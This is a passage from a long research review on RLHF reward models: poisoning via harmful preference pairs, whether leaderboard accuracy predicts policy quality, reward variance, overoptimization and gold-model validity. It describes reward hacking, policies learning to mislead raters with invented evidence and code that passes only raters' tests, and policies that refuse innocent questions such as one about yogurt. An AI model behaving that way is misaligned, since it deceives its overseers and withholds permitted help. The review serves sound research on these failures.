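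RewardBench 2 scores fell by about 5 points for the Llama-based model and 3 for the Qwen-based one. The damaged Llama-based models still outscored the undamaged Qwen-based model, so a developer choosing by the leaderboard would have preferred them. Scores in RewardBench 2's Safety domain fell by 7 to 12 points, but that domain tests whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests, whereas the training pairs involved bad answers to innocent questions. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions such as what to do when bored, where the Llama-based models favoured the harmful response in 17% and 37% of pairs.

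#### The politeness control

To test whether any narrow fine-tuning could disrupt a reward model's preferences, Puri and Prakash trained further copies on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled better. These copies favoured the harmful response in 9.5% of test pairs for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen, so the harmful content caused most of the reversal.

The control is imperfect because the polite responses were also longer, hedged more and often left out specifics. Harmful advice also tends to be reassuring, so training on politeness may have taught the model to reward reassurance. The result is still relevant to Anwar and colleagues' question about what a reward model learns from a few corrective examples, because a thousand harmless-looking pairs made this model less reliable about harm.

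#### Comparison with language models

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the harmful pairs, either with DPO or with supervised fine-tuning on only the harmful responses. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the harmful response in the test pairs.

| Base model and training pairs | Language model before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after training |
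|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but the measures for reward models and language models differ. A language model counted as favouring the harmful response if it gave that response a higher average log probability per token, which also depends on how natural the wording is. DPO's implicit reward would remove some of that effect by subtracting the starting model's log probability. The Llama language model trained with DPO also wrote 800 answers of its own to the open-ended questions, and none was misaligned.

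#### Compression and rotation

The reversal involved two changes to the last token's hidden state, from which the scalar head computes the score. The score is the product of the hidden state's length, the head's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the original Llama-based model, the hidden state has a length of about 145 and the head a length of about 1. The hidden states of sound responses are at an average angle of 77.9° to the head and those of harmful responses at 92.8°, which gives scores of about 30 and −7.

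The first change was compression, in which the angle between the hidden states of a sound response and a harmful one shrank from 27.6° to about 4°. This also happened in the politeness control, so it comes from narrow fine-tuning in general. In the control, compression cut the average gap between the two responses' scores from 37 points to about 3. This barely affects RewardBench 2 results, which depend only on which response scores higher, but RLHF depends on the size of the gap.

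The second change, a small rotation, occurred only with harmful data. In the control, sound responses were still about 1.2° closer to the head than harmful ones after compression. In the models trained on harmful pairs, the harmful responses were closer, by 1.05° to 1.42°. At a length of 145, a difference of 1.05° corresponds to about 2.6 points, enough to reverse most choices. The head moved by less than half a degree.

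Compression also came first. After 10 of 63 training steps, the Llama-based models had lost about 70% of the original difference in angle to the head but still favoured the harmful response in only 3% to 8% of pairs. Puri and Prakash point out that this does not prove compression is necessary. Testing that would require fine-tuning a model while forcing it to keep its original score gaps.

### What the labels leave open

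In all three controlled comparisons, the labels were compatible with several reward models, and something else determined which one training produced. Preference pairs rarely bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so the reward model kept the base model's leanings. Pairs that rank "yes" above "no" fit both a reward for agreement and a reward for the word "yes", and which one the model learned depended on how it computed its score. The medical pairs fit both a preference for harmful medical advice and a preference for harmful advice in general, but training produced something close to the general one. New pairs from the same source can't distinguish these possibilities, because the competing reward models would rank them the same way.

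The results also suggest that generalizing by meaning has a drawback. Explicit reward models apply the preferences they learn to new wording, which helps when those preferences are good, but the same ability may have spread harmful preferences from medicine to home safety. If so, DPO's implicit reward should spread them less, and the lower figures for DPO suggest that it does. Scoring those DPO models with their implicit reward on the same test pairs would be a fairer comparison.

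These three studies cover a narrow range of models. None of them trained a reward model with more than 8 billion parameters, although the inherited-values study also examined existing reward models with up to 27 billion and language models with up to 70 billion. Almost all the base models were Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and both reward models in the harmful-pairs experiment came from Skywork. Nobody has run these comparisons on the much larger reward models now in use, on process reward models, or on generative reward models that reason before they judge. None of the studies trained a policy against its reward models either, so nobody has measured how much of an inherited value or a reversed preference would reach a policy.

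## Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

Developers who choose a reward model from a leaderboard assume that the model best at ranking fixed pairs will also train the best policy. Malik and colleagues' results support this for best-of-n sampling, but among decent reward models they found almost no link between benchmark scores and the results of PPO. Other teams, using different reward models and training methods, report correlations ranging from below zero to 0.80.

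### People's votes on trained policies

The best evidence that accuracy predicts the results of training comes from people's votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the responses of two anonymous language models. The other has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each.

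To find out which scores predict the results of training, the team used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's choices among them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models. The table uses figures from *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues), the team's online account of the benchmark.

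| Reward model | Agreement with human votes on hard prompts | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
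| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.7, and accuracy predicted the votes better than any other measure Frick and colleagues computed from the human comparisons. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models predicted almost nothing about the votes, perhaps because training depends on individual comparisons. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

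With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96. The measured value is probably too high, because it was the best result from many measures. The optimization was also mild, because the reward models judged only the starting model's responses, not the new policy's. Frick and colleagues also found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training among top reward models, so accuracy predicted those results only when they measured it on suitable pairs.

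### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled the errors directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels at random for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of a proxy and a gold model. They then optimized the same Llama model against every reward model, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and calculated

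$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{rise in gold reward when optimizing the proxy}}{\text{rise in gold reward when optimizing the gold model}}$$

In a simple case, accuracy determines this share. Suppose the proxy and gold scores of the policy's responses are jointly normal with correlation ρ. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \qquad\qquad \text{share of gain kept} = \rho$$

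The second formula is the regressional case of Goodhart's law, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. A reward model with 70% accuracy would keep 59% of the gain, and one with 80% accuracy would keep 81%.

The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which seems harsh. But their design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is, because their reward models differed mainly in how much random noise was in their training labels, whereas public reward models also differ in their biases, base models and training data.

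The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the results. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a good response with a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy further. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-n sampling, but only at 0.15 under PPO. Using more responses per prompt made accuracy more predictive, even with the same total number of labels, but taking the test responses from the policy itself did not reliably help.

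### The same ranking with different spreads

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gap between two scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to a prompt.

Consider two scorers that both rank four responses perfectly and use the same range, from 0 to 1.

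| Response | How often the policy writes it | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About a third of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | About a third of the time | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Poor | About a third of the time | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scorer B uses nearly all of its range to separate gibberish from everything else. The reward variance is 0.107 for scorer A and 0.00027 for scorer B, a factor of 400.

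In the simplest kind of policy, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The good response's logit therefore starts to rise at a rate of 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.133 with scorer A and 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.0067 with scorer B. Training with scorer B takes 20 times as long to reach the same point. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same response with either scorer.

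A KL penalty changes the end point of training as well as its speed. At β = 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF produces the good response 98% of the time with scorer A and only 40% with scorer B. Some algorithms reduce this problem. GRPO, for example, divides the scores for each prompt by their spread, which would make the two scorers almost equivalent here.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. However accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. Reward variance also depends on the responses the policy generates, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

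They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. One was a copy of the gold model with its scores squeezed together in the same order, which gave it 100% accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

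The negative figure depends partly on including an artificial reward model that no developer would build. The theorem is about speed, and when training went on for longer, the gold reward levelled off sooner with ordinary proxies than with the gold model itself, and sometimes fell. A reward model needs both accuracy and variance. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match.

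### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows that some errors are harmless and a few are useful. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (gold reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time, and bad ones (−1) the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the mediocre response's logit starts to rise about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy can get stuck writing the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this.

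Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training generally doesn't make such a response more common. They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but still poorly, since its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

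### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues found the clearest reversal, in a study of generative reward models that judge short stories. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using votes to decide which story was better. The resulting model, called the gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled the data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half were answer-only judges, which give just a verdict, and half were reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first.

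At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to label. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

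| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. Their policies also lost less after peaking, an average of 60 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

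Accuracy did not identify the best version of a single judge either. Over 300 training steps, a reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version saved at step 250 was 79.2% accurate but trained a better policy than the final version did.

These results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently. The answer-only judges learned to copy the gold labels through supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The same confound affects *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where only the reasoning judges have a reinforcement learning stage.

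The stories may not have been better by any other standard. The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies in two of the settings, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also show only one training run for each combination of policy and judge, and their intervals don't cover variation between runs.

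Even so, the same gold judge provided the labels for the accuracy test and rated the policies. By its standard, training with the more accurate judges usually produced worse policies.

### Measuring the gap between proxy and gold

If accuracy is a poor guide, a developer could measure overoptimization directly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems. They ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 responses and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold rewards. If f is the gold curve and g the proxy curve, the degree of overoptimization is

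$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where k is the largest amount of optimization tested. A γ of 0 means the curves coincide. A γ of 1 means the area between them is as large as the area under the gold curve.

Across the reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO. It also tracked the results of best-of-64 sampling closely, but that is less informative because γ comes from best-of-n sampling, partly on the same problems.

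Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 model calls. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 tests that need fewer calls to see which would give similar results. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these tests explained for one policy, when the gold reward was whether the final answer was correct.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
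| One written by a person | One from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 |
| One person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| One person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random language model | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution (RM-Bench's design) | 0.41 |
| Three from random language models | Three from random language models | 0.94 |

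RewardBench's design did badly partly because its correct solutions look different from its incorrect ones. The correct solutions, written by people, averaged 219 tokens, and the incorrect, machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. The most informative tests used several solutions from different language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise reports that comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones predicted policy results well, while RewardBench predicted them weakly.

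The tests that matched γ best were not the best at predicting the PPO results. One test had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the PPO results, while another had an r² of 0.83 with the PPO results. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ is useful for checking a benchmark but shouldn't be the goal when designing one. Outside mathematics, they tested their approach only on code and safety, and only with best-of-16 sampling.

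### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model also produces a reason for its verdict, which can be checked. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than a point, and used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

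The two judges differed in how often they reached a correct verdict for the wrong reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks the more sympathetic of two replies, but because it has a bulleted list. To measure spurious correctness, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

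The fidelity score counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reason are right. Across the reward models used to train policies, this score correlated with the policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

They then trained judges to meet this stricter standard. With a 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way, the average policy score rose from 53.9 before training to 61.7. A judge trained only for correct verdicts brought it to 59.4, barely above the 59.1 reached with the original Qwen3-14B.

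The correlations are strong, but they rest on only about seven reward models, two of which the team had trained to do well on the fidelity score. All but RRM-32B came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy, so the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found could explain part of the collapse. A response may be preferable for several good reasons, and the method can reject those that differ from Gemini's. The reason a reward model states may also not be what produced its verdict. The method can't assess reward models with a scalar head, because they give no reasons.

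Lai and colleagues' results may explain why the reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' study failed. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges in much the same way. They suggest that such judges may learn reasoning that fits the training pairs but fails on a policy's new responses, although nobody has checked the reasons their judges gave.

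### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in several ways at once. Accuracy looks useful when the reward models range from terrible to good, when the optimization is mild, or when the test pairs resemble the responses the reward model will score. It looks much less useful when a developer has to choose between several good reward models for reinforcement learning, which is the choice that matters most in practice.

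A decisive experiment would start with about 50 reward models that are all good enough to use. If nine reward models show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.87. With 50, the range shrinks to about 0.26 to 0.68. The set should include different base models, training data and designs. If the experiment compares reasoning judges with answer-only judges, both should have the same kind of training.

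Before training any policy, the researchers would record each reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs, its accuracy on the policy's own responses, its reward variance, γ and, where it applies, the fidelity score. They would then train policies from several lineages with at least two algorithms, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Three policies, two algorithms and three seeds would require 900 runs, so the policies would have to be small.

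People would need to rate the policies at several points in training, because a policy trained with a reward model can perform very well and then decline steeply. Their ratings should also cover the qualities that the benchmark tests. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier studies for relying on indirect measures, such as general question-answering tests or ratings from a language model given no specific criteria.

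The researchers would fit their predictions on half of the reward models and test them on the rest. If accuracy on fixed pairs predicted the ranking of the remaining policies about as well as the other measures, developers could rely on leaderboards. If only the measures that use the policy's own responses worked, developers would have to test reward models separately for each policy. If none of the measures worked, developers would have to compare reward models by training policies with them.

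## Whether the reference standard can be trusted

Of the studies in the last section, only the one by Frick and colleagues had people rate the trained policies. Most of the others compared a proxy with a gold model, as did many of the earlier optimization experiments. If the gold model predicts people's judgments poorly, these experiments measure how far the two models diverge and reveal little about those judgments.

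### Why researchers use a gold model

The main reason is that measuring small effects with human labels is expensive. In the earlier made-up example of best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward was 1.18 standard deviations at 100 samples and 1.25 at the peak. Even perfect judges would prefer the response from the peak only about 52% of the time, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500 comparisons. For *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on learning from feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison. At that rate, one point on a curve costs $750, and eight curves with 20 points each cost $120,000.

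A gold model costs very little to run and always gives the same answer. Gao and colleagues tried drawing their gold labels at random, which better imitates inconsistent raters, but went back to fixed labels because the results were noisier.

The gold model's scores may differ from the judgments of the people whose labels it was trained on. Those labels may also differ from what the people want.

### Gold models and the people they imitate

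The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human labels in 75.2% of validation comparisons. This is closer to the highest achievable agreement than it looks, because human labels contain errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that two researchers comparing summaries agreed only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, which is also how often a perfect gold model would agree with one of them.

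The more serious problem is that a gold model's errors don't average out. If 25 raters each pick the better response 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A gold model with 70% accuracy makes the same mistakes however often researchers query it, and a proxy trained on its labels learns to reproduce them.

To compare human and synthetic standards, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models and policies on labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a panel of 13 simulated raters with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. The kind of rater that supplied the labels also judged the resulting policies. With crowdworkers, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising, so overoptimization is not just an artefact of gold models. The win rate also fell with the simulated panel, but not with GPT-4 alone.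 Under GPT-4, best-of-1,024 sampling also scored much higher than PPO, although people had preferred PPO.

GPT-4's rate of agreement with people did not predict this. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 matched the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. But GPT-4 was far more consistent, with its labels differing from its own majority verdict about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy then overoptimizes. If so, people's ratings may start to fall sooner than experiments with perfectly consistent gold labels indicate.

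### Using repeated human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, avoid the gold model by reusing datasets in which several people rated each summary, translation or story. In their main tests, they give more weight to items with higher proxy scores, without generating new text, and calculate how the average human rating changes. They use the exponential reweighting that is the exact solution for RLHF. The proxy is usually one rater's scores, and the reference is the average of the other raters' scores. In one test the proxy is GPT-4o.

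Write J for the human rating, r for the proxy score, σ for the standard deviation of r, and K for the KL divergence. When K is small, the gain in human rating is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK \qquad\text{with}\qquad A = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma}$$

Weighting items by $e^{tr}$ raises the average rating by about t × Cov(J, r) and uses about t²σ²/2 nats. Setting t²σ²/2 equal to K and solving for t gives the formula's first term. If the proxy and the human rating correlate at 0.5, this term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at K = 0.10. The second term corrects for gains that speed up or level off. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law has the same form, with distance d = √K.

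Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. The table shows the average gain and prediction error at K = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Error with A only | Error with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
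| Stories, one rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

These are good predictions of real human ratings, but only for very weak optimization. Best-of-2 sampling has a KL of about 0.19 nats, while the overoptimization experiments run to several nats or more. The study therefore supports the start of the curve but doesn't test the decline. Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO and got about half the gain that the ideal reweighting would give at the same KL. They measured that gain with a second reward model, so the study has no human ratings of a trained policy.

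### A reward for refusing to discuss yogurt

An easier check is to score the finished responses with a reward model that was not used in training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", using a separate reward model for each goal. They then used held-out reward models to rescore the responses from their policy and from rival methods.

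On one dataset, policies set to prioritize harmlessness refused innocent questions, including "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the held-out one penalized them. The problem occurred with every method, which suggests that the cause is the training reward rather than any one way of optimizing it. The second dataset consists of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct, so testing on it alone would have missed the problem.

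The check worked because the two reward models made different mistakes. It is less useful when the models have a common origin, like the Qwen3 judges in Raychev and colleagues' study. A disagreement also shows only that at least one model is wrong. Anyone can see which one is wrong about yogurt, but an expert would have to resolve a disagreement over a long medical answer.

### Do optimized policies mislead people?

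Held-out reward models usually learn from human labels too, so they may miss the mistakes that people make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who trained reward models on flipped labels.)

In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. The researchers took the correct answers from readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

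| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The reading policies made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less.

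#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible. The code cut each passage so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. The policy could still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they reran the original setup, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

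Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than one feature of the older setup. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

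*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that training software often cuts inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long sources. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should answer questions about text missing from its input.

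The human ratings still show that raters can approve more of a policy's wrong answers without the policy becoming more accurate, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real, and add that the problem has already appeared in production systems optimized on feedback from their own users.

### When raters disagree

Raters also disagree when no policy has learned to mislead them. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. But the researchers had trained the labellers to share their judgement and given them regular feedback. Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. High agreement may therefore show how carefully a team chose and trained its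 raters, and is weaker evidence of whether the wider public would agree.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which more labels can average out. In Choi and colleagues' summary data, adding a second expert rating reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. But some comes from people wanting different things, and averaging hides those differences.

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose A only 5% of the time. Together they choose A 59% of the time, so a reward model that fits the labels scores A 0.36 points higher than B. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, the exact solution for RLHF at β = 0.1 writes A 97% of the time, so the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never get it. The scores don't show this disagreement, because the gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A, choosing it 59% of the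 time.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result about policies trained on an average of several preferences. If a change helps one set of preferences and harms another by the same amount, the average still rises whenever the harmed set has less than half the weight. With 20% of the weight on the harmed set, the average rises by 0.6 points for every point that set loses. Their harmlessness and helpfulness reward models conflicted strongly on one dataset, ranking pairs of responses the same way only 26% of the time, whereas unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

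RMGAP and Personalized RewardBench use fixed comparisons to test for differences in people's preferences, but an optimization experiment can't detect these differences if its gold model gives each response a single score. The gold reward could rise throughout training while the policy became worse for a large minority of people.

### The case for synthetic standards

Using a gold model as a synthetic standard isolates the reward model's own errors. With human labels, a decline in quality could come from careless raters, a shared human bias or a reward model that generalizes badly, and these causes are hard to separate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the synthetic approach by arguing that a small proxy imitates a large gold model much as a large reward model imitates the far more complex judgement of people. This analogy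 is weaker when the gold model and the proxy share a base model.

Other researchers can also repeat a synthetic experiment exactly. Chandna and colleagues found the faults in Wen and colleagues' study by rerunning its automatic part. To repeat the human part, they would have had to hire new raters, who might have judged differently.

Synthetic standards can also be accurate enough to compare training methods. When Dubois and colleagues trained the same methods in simulation and on human labels, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But the simulated labels worked much less well than human ones for training a policy that people would use. A PPO policy trained on the simulated panel's labels won 43% of human comparisons against a standard OpenAI model, no better than the 44% it won before PPO training. A PPO policy trained on human labels won 55%.

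### A test with people

A direct test would have people and several gold models judge the same responses along the whole curve. Four reward models from different base models, two optimization methods and ten levels of optimization would give 80 points. At each point, raters would compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's on 2,500 prompts, for a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With three raters per comparison, the experiment would need 600,000 judgements, about nine times the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. The judgements would cost about $180,000 at the crowdworkers' rate in AlpacaFarm.

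Some of the prompts should have answers that a program can check, so that researchers can compare approval with correctness at every point. For the rest, experts with no time limit could check 250 responses at each of three points on each of the eight curves (the start, the peak and the end), or 6,000 in all. The researchers should also record which rater made each judgement, to see whether the ratings of different groups move in opposite directions, which may not be visible in the average. If they publish all the responses, others can later score them with new gold models.

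The most important features to compare are where each curve turns down and how steeply it falls. Gold models whose curves match those from human ratings on both could reasonably stand in for people in similar experiments. A more worrying result would be human approval that kept rising while correctness fell, because human ratings would then be an unreliable standard.

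## Whether more capable policies change the pattern of failure

Most of the failures described so far do not require the policy to have any understanding of the reward model. Tiwari and colleagues' small policy, for example, learned to answer every mathematics problem with the same sentence. A policy that reasons well might instead infer what the reward model scores highly and aim for that. Results from weaker policies would then be a poor guide to how stronger ones will fail.

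In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy overoptimized no more than their smaller one and moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. One explanation they offer is that RLHF works like Bayesian inference with the starting policy as the prior, so a larger policy may only be a better model of the human demonstrations. They also suggested that more capable policies might abruptly change the overoptimization curves they measured. Their comparison of two GPT-3 models is weak evidence about policies that reason at length before they answer.

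### Trial and error, and reasoning about the grader

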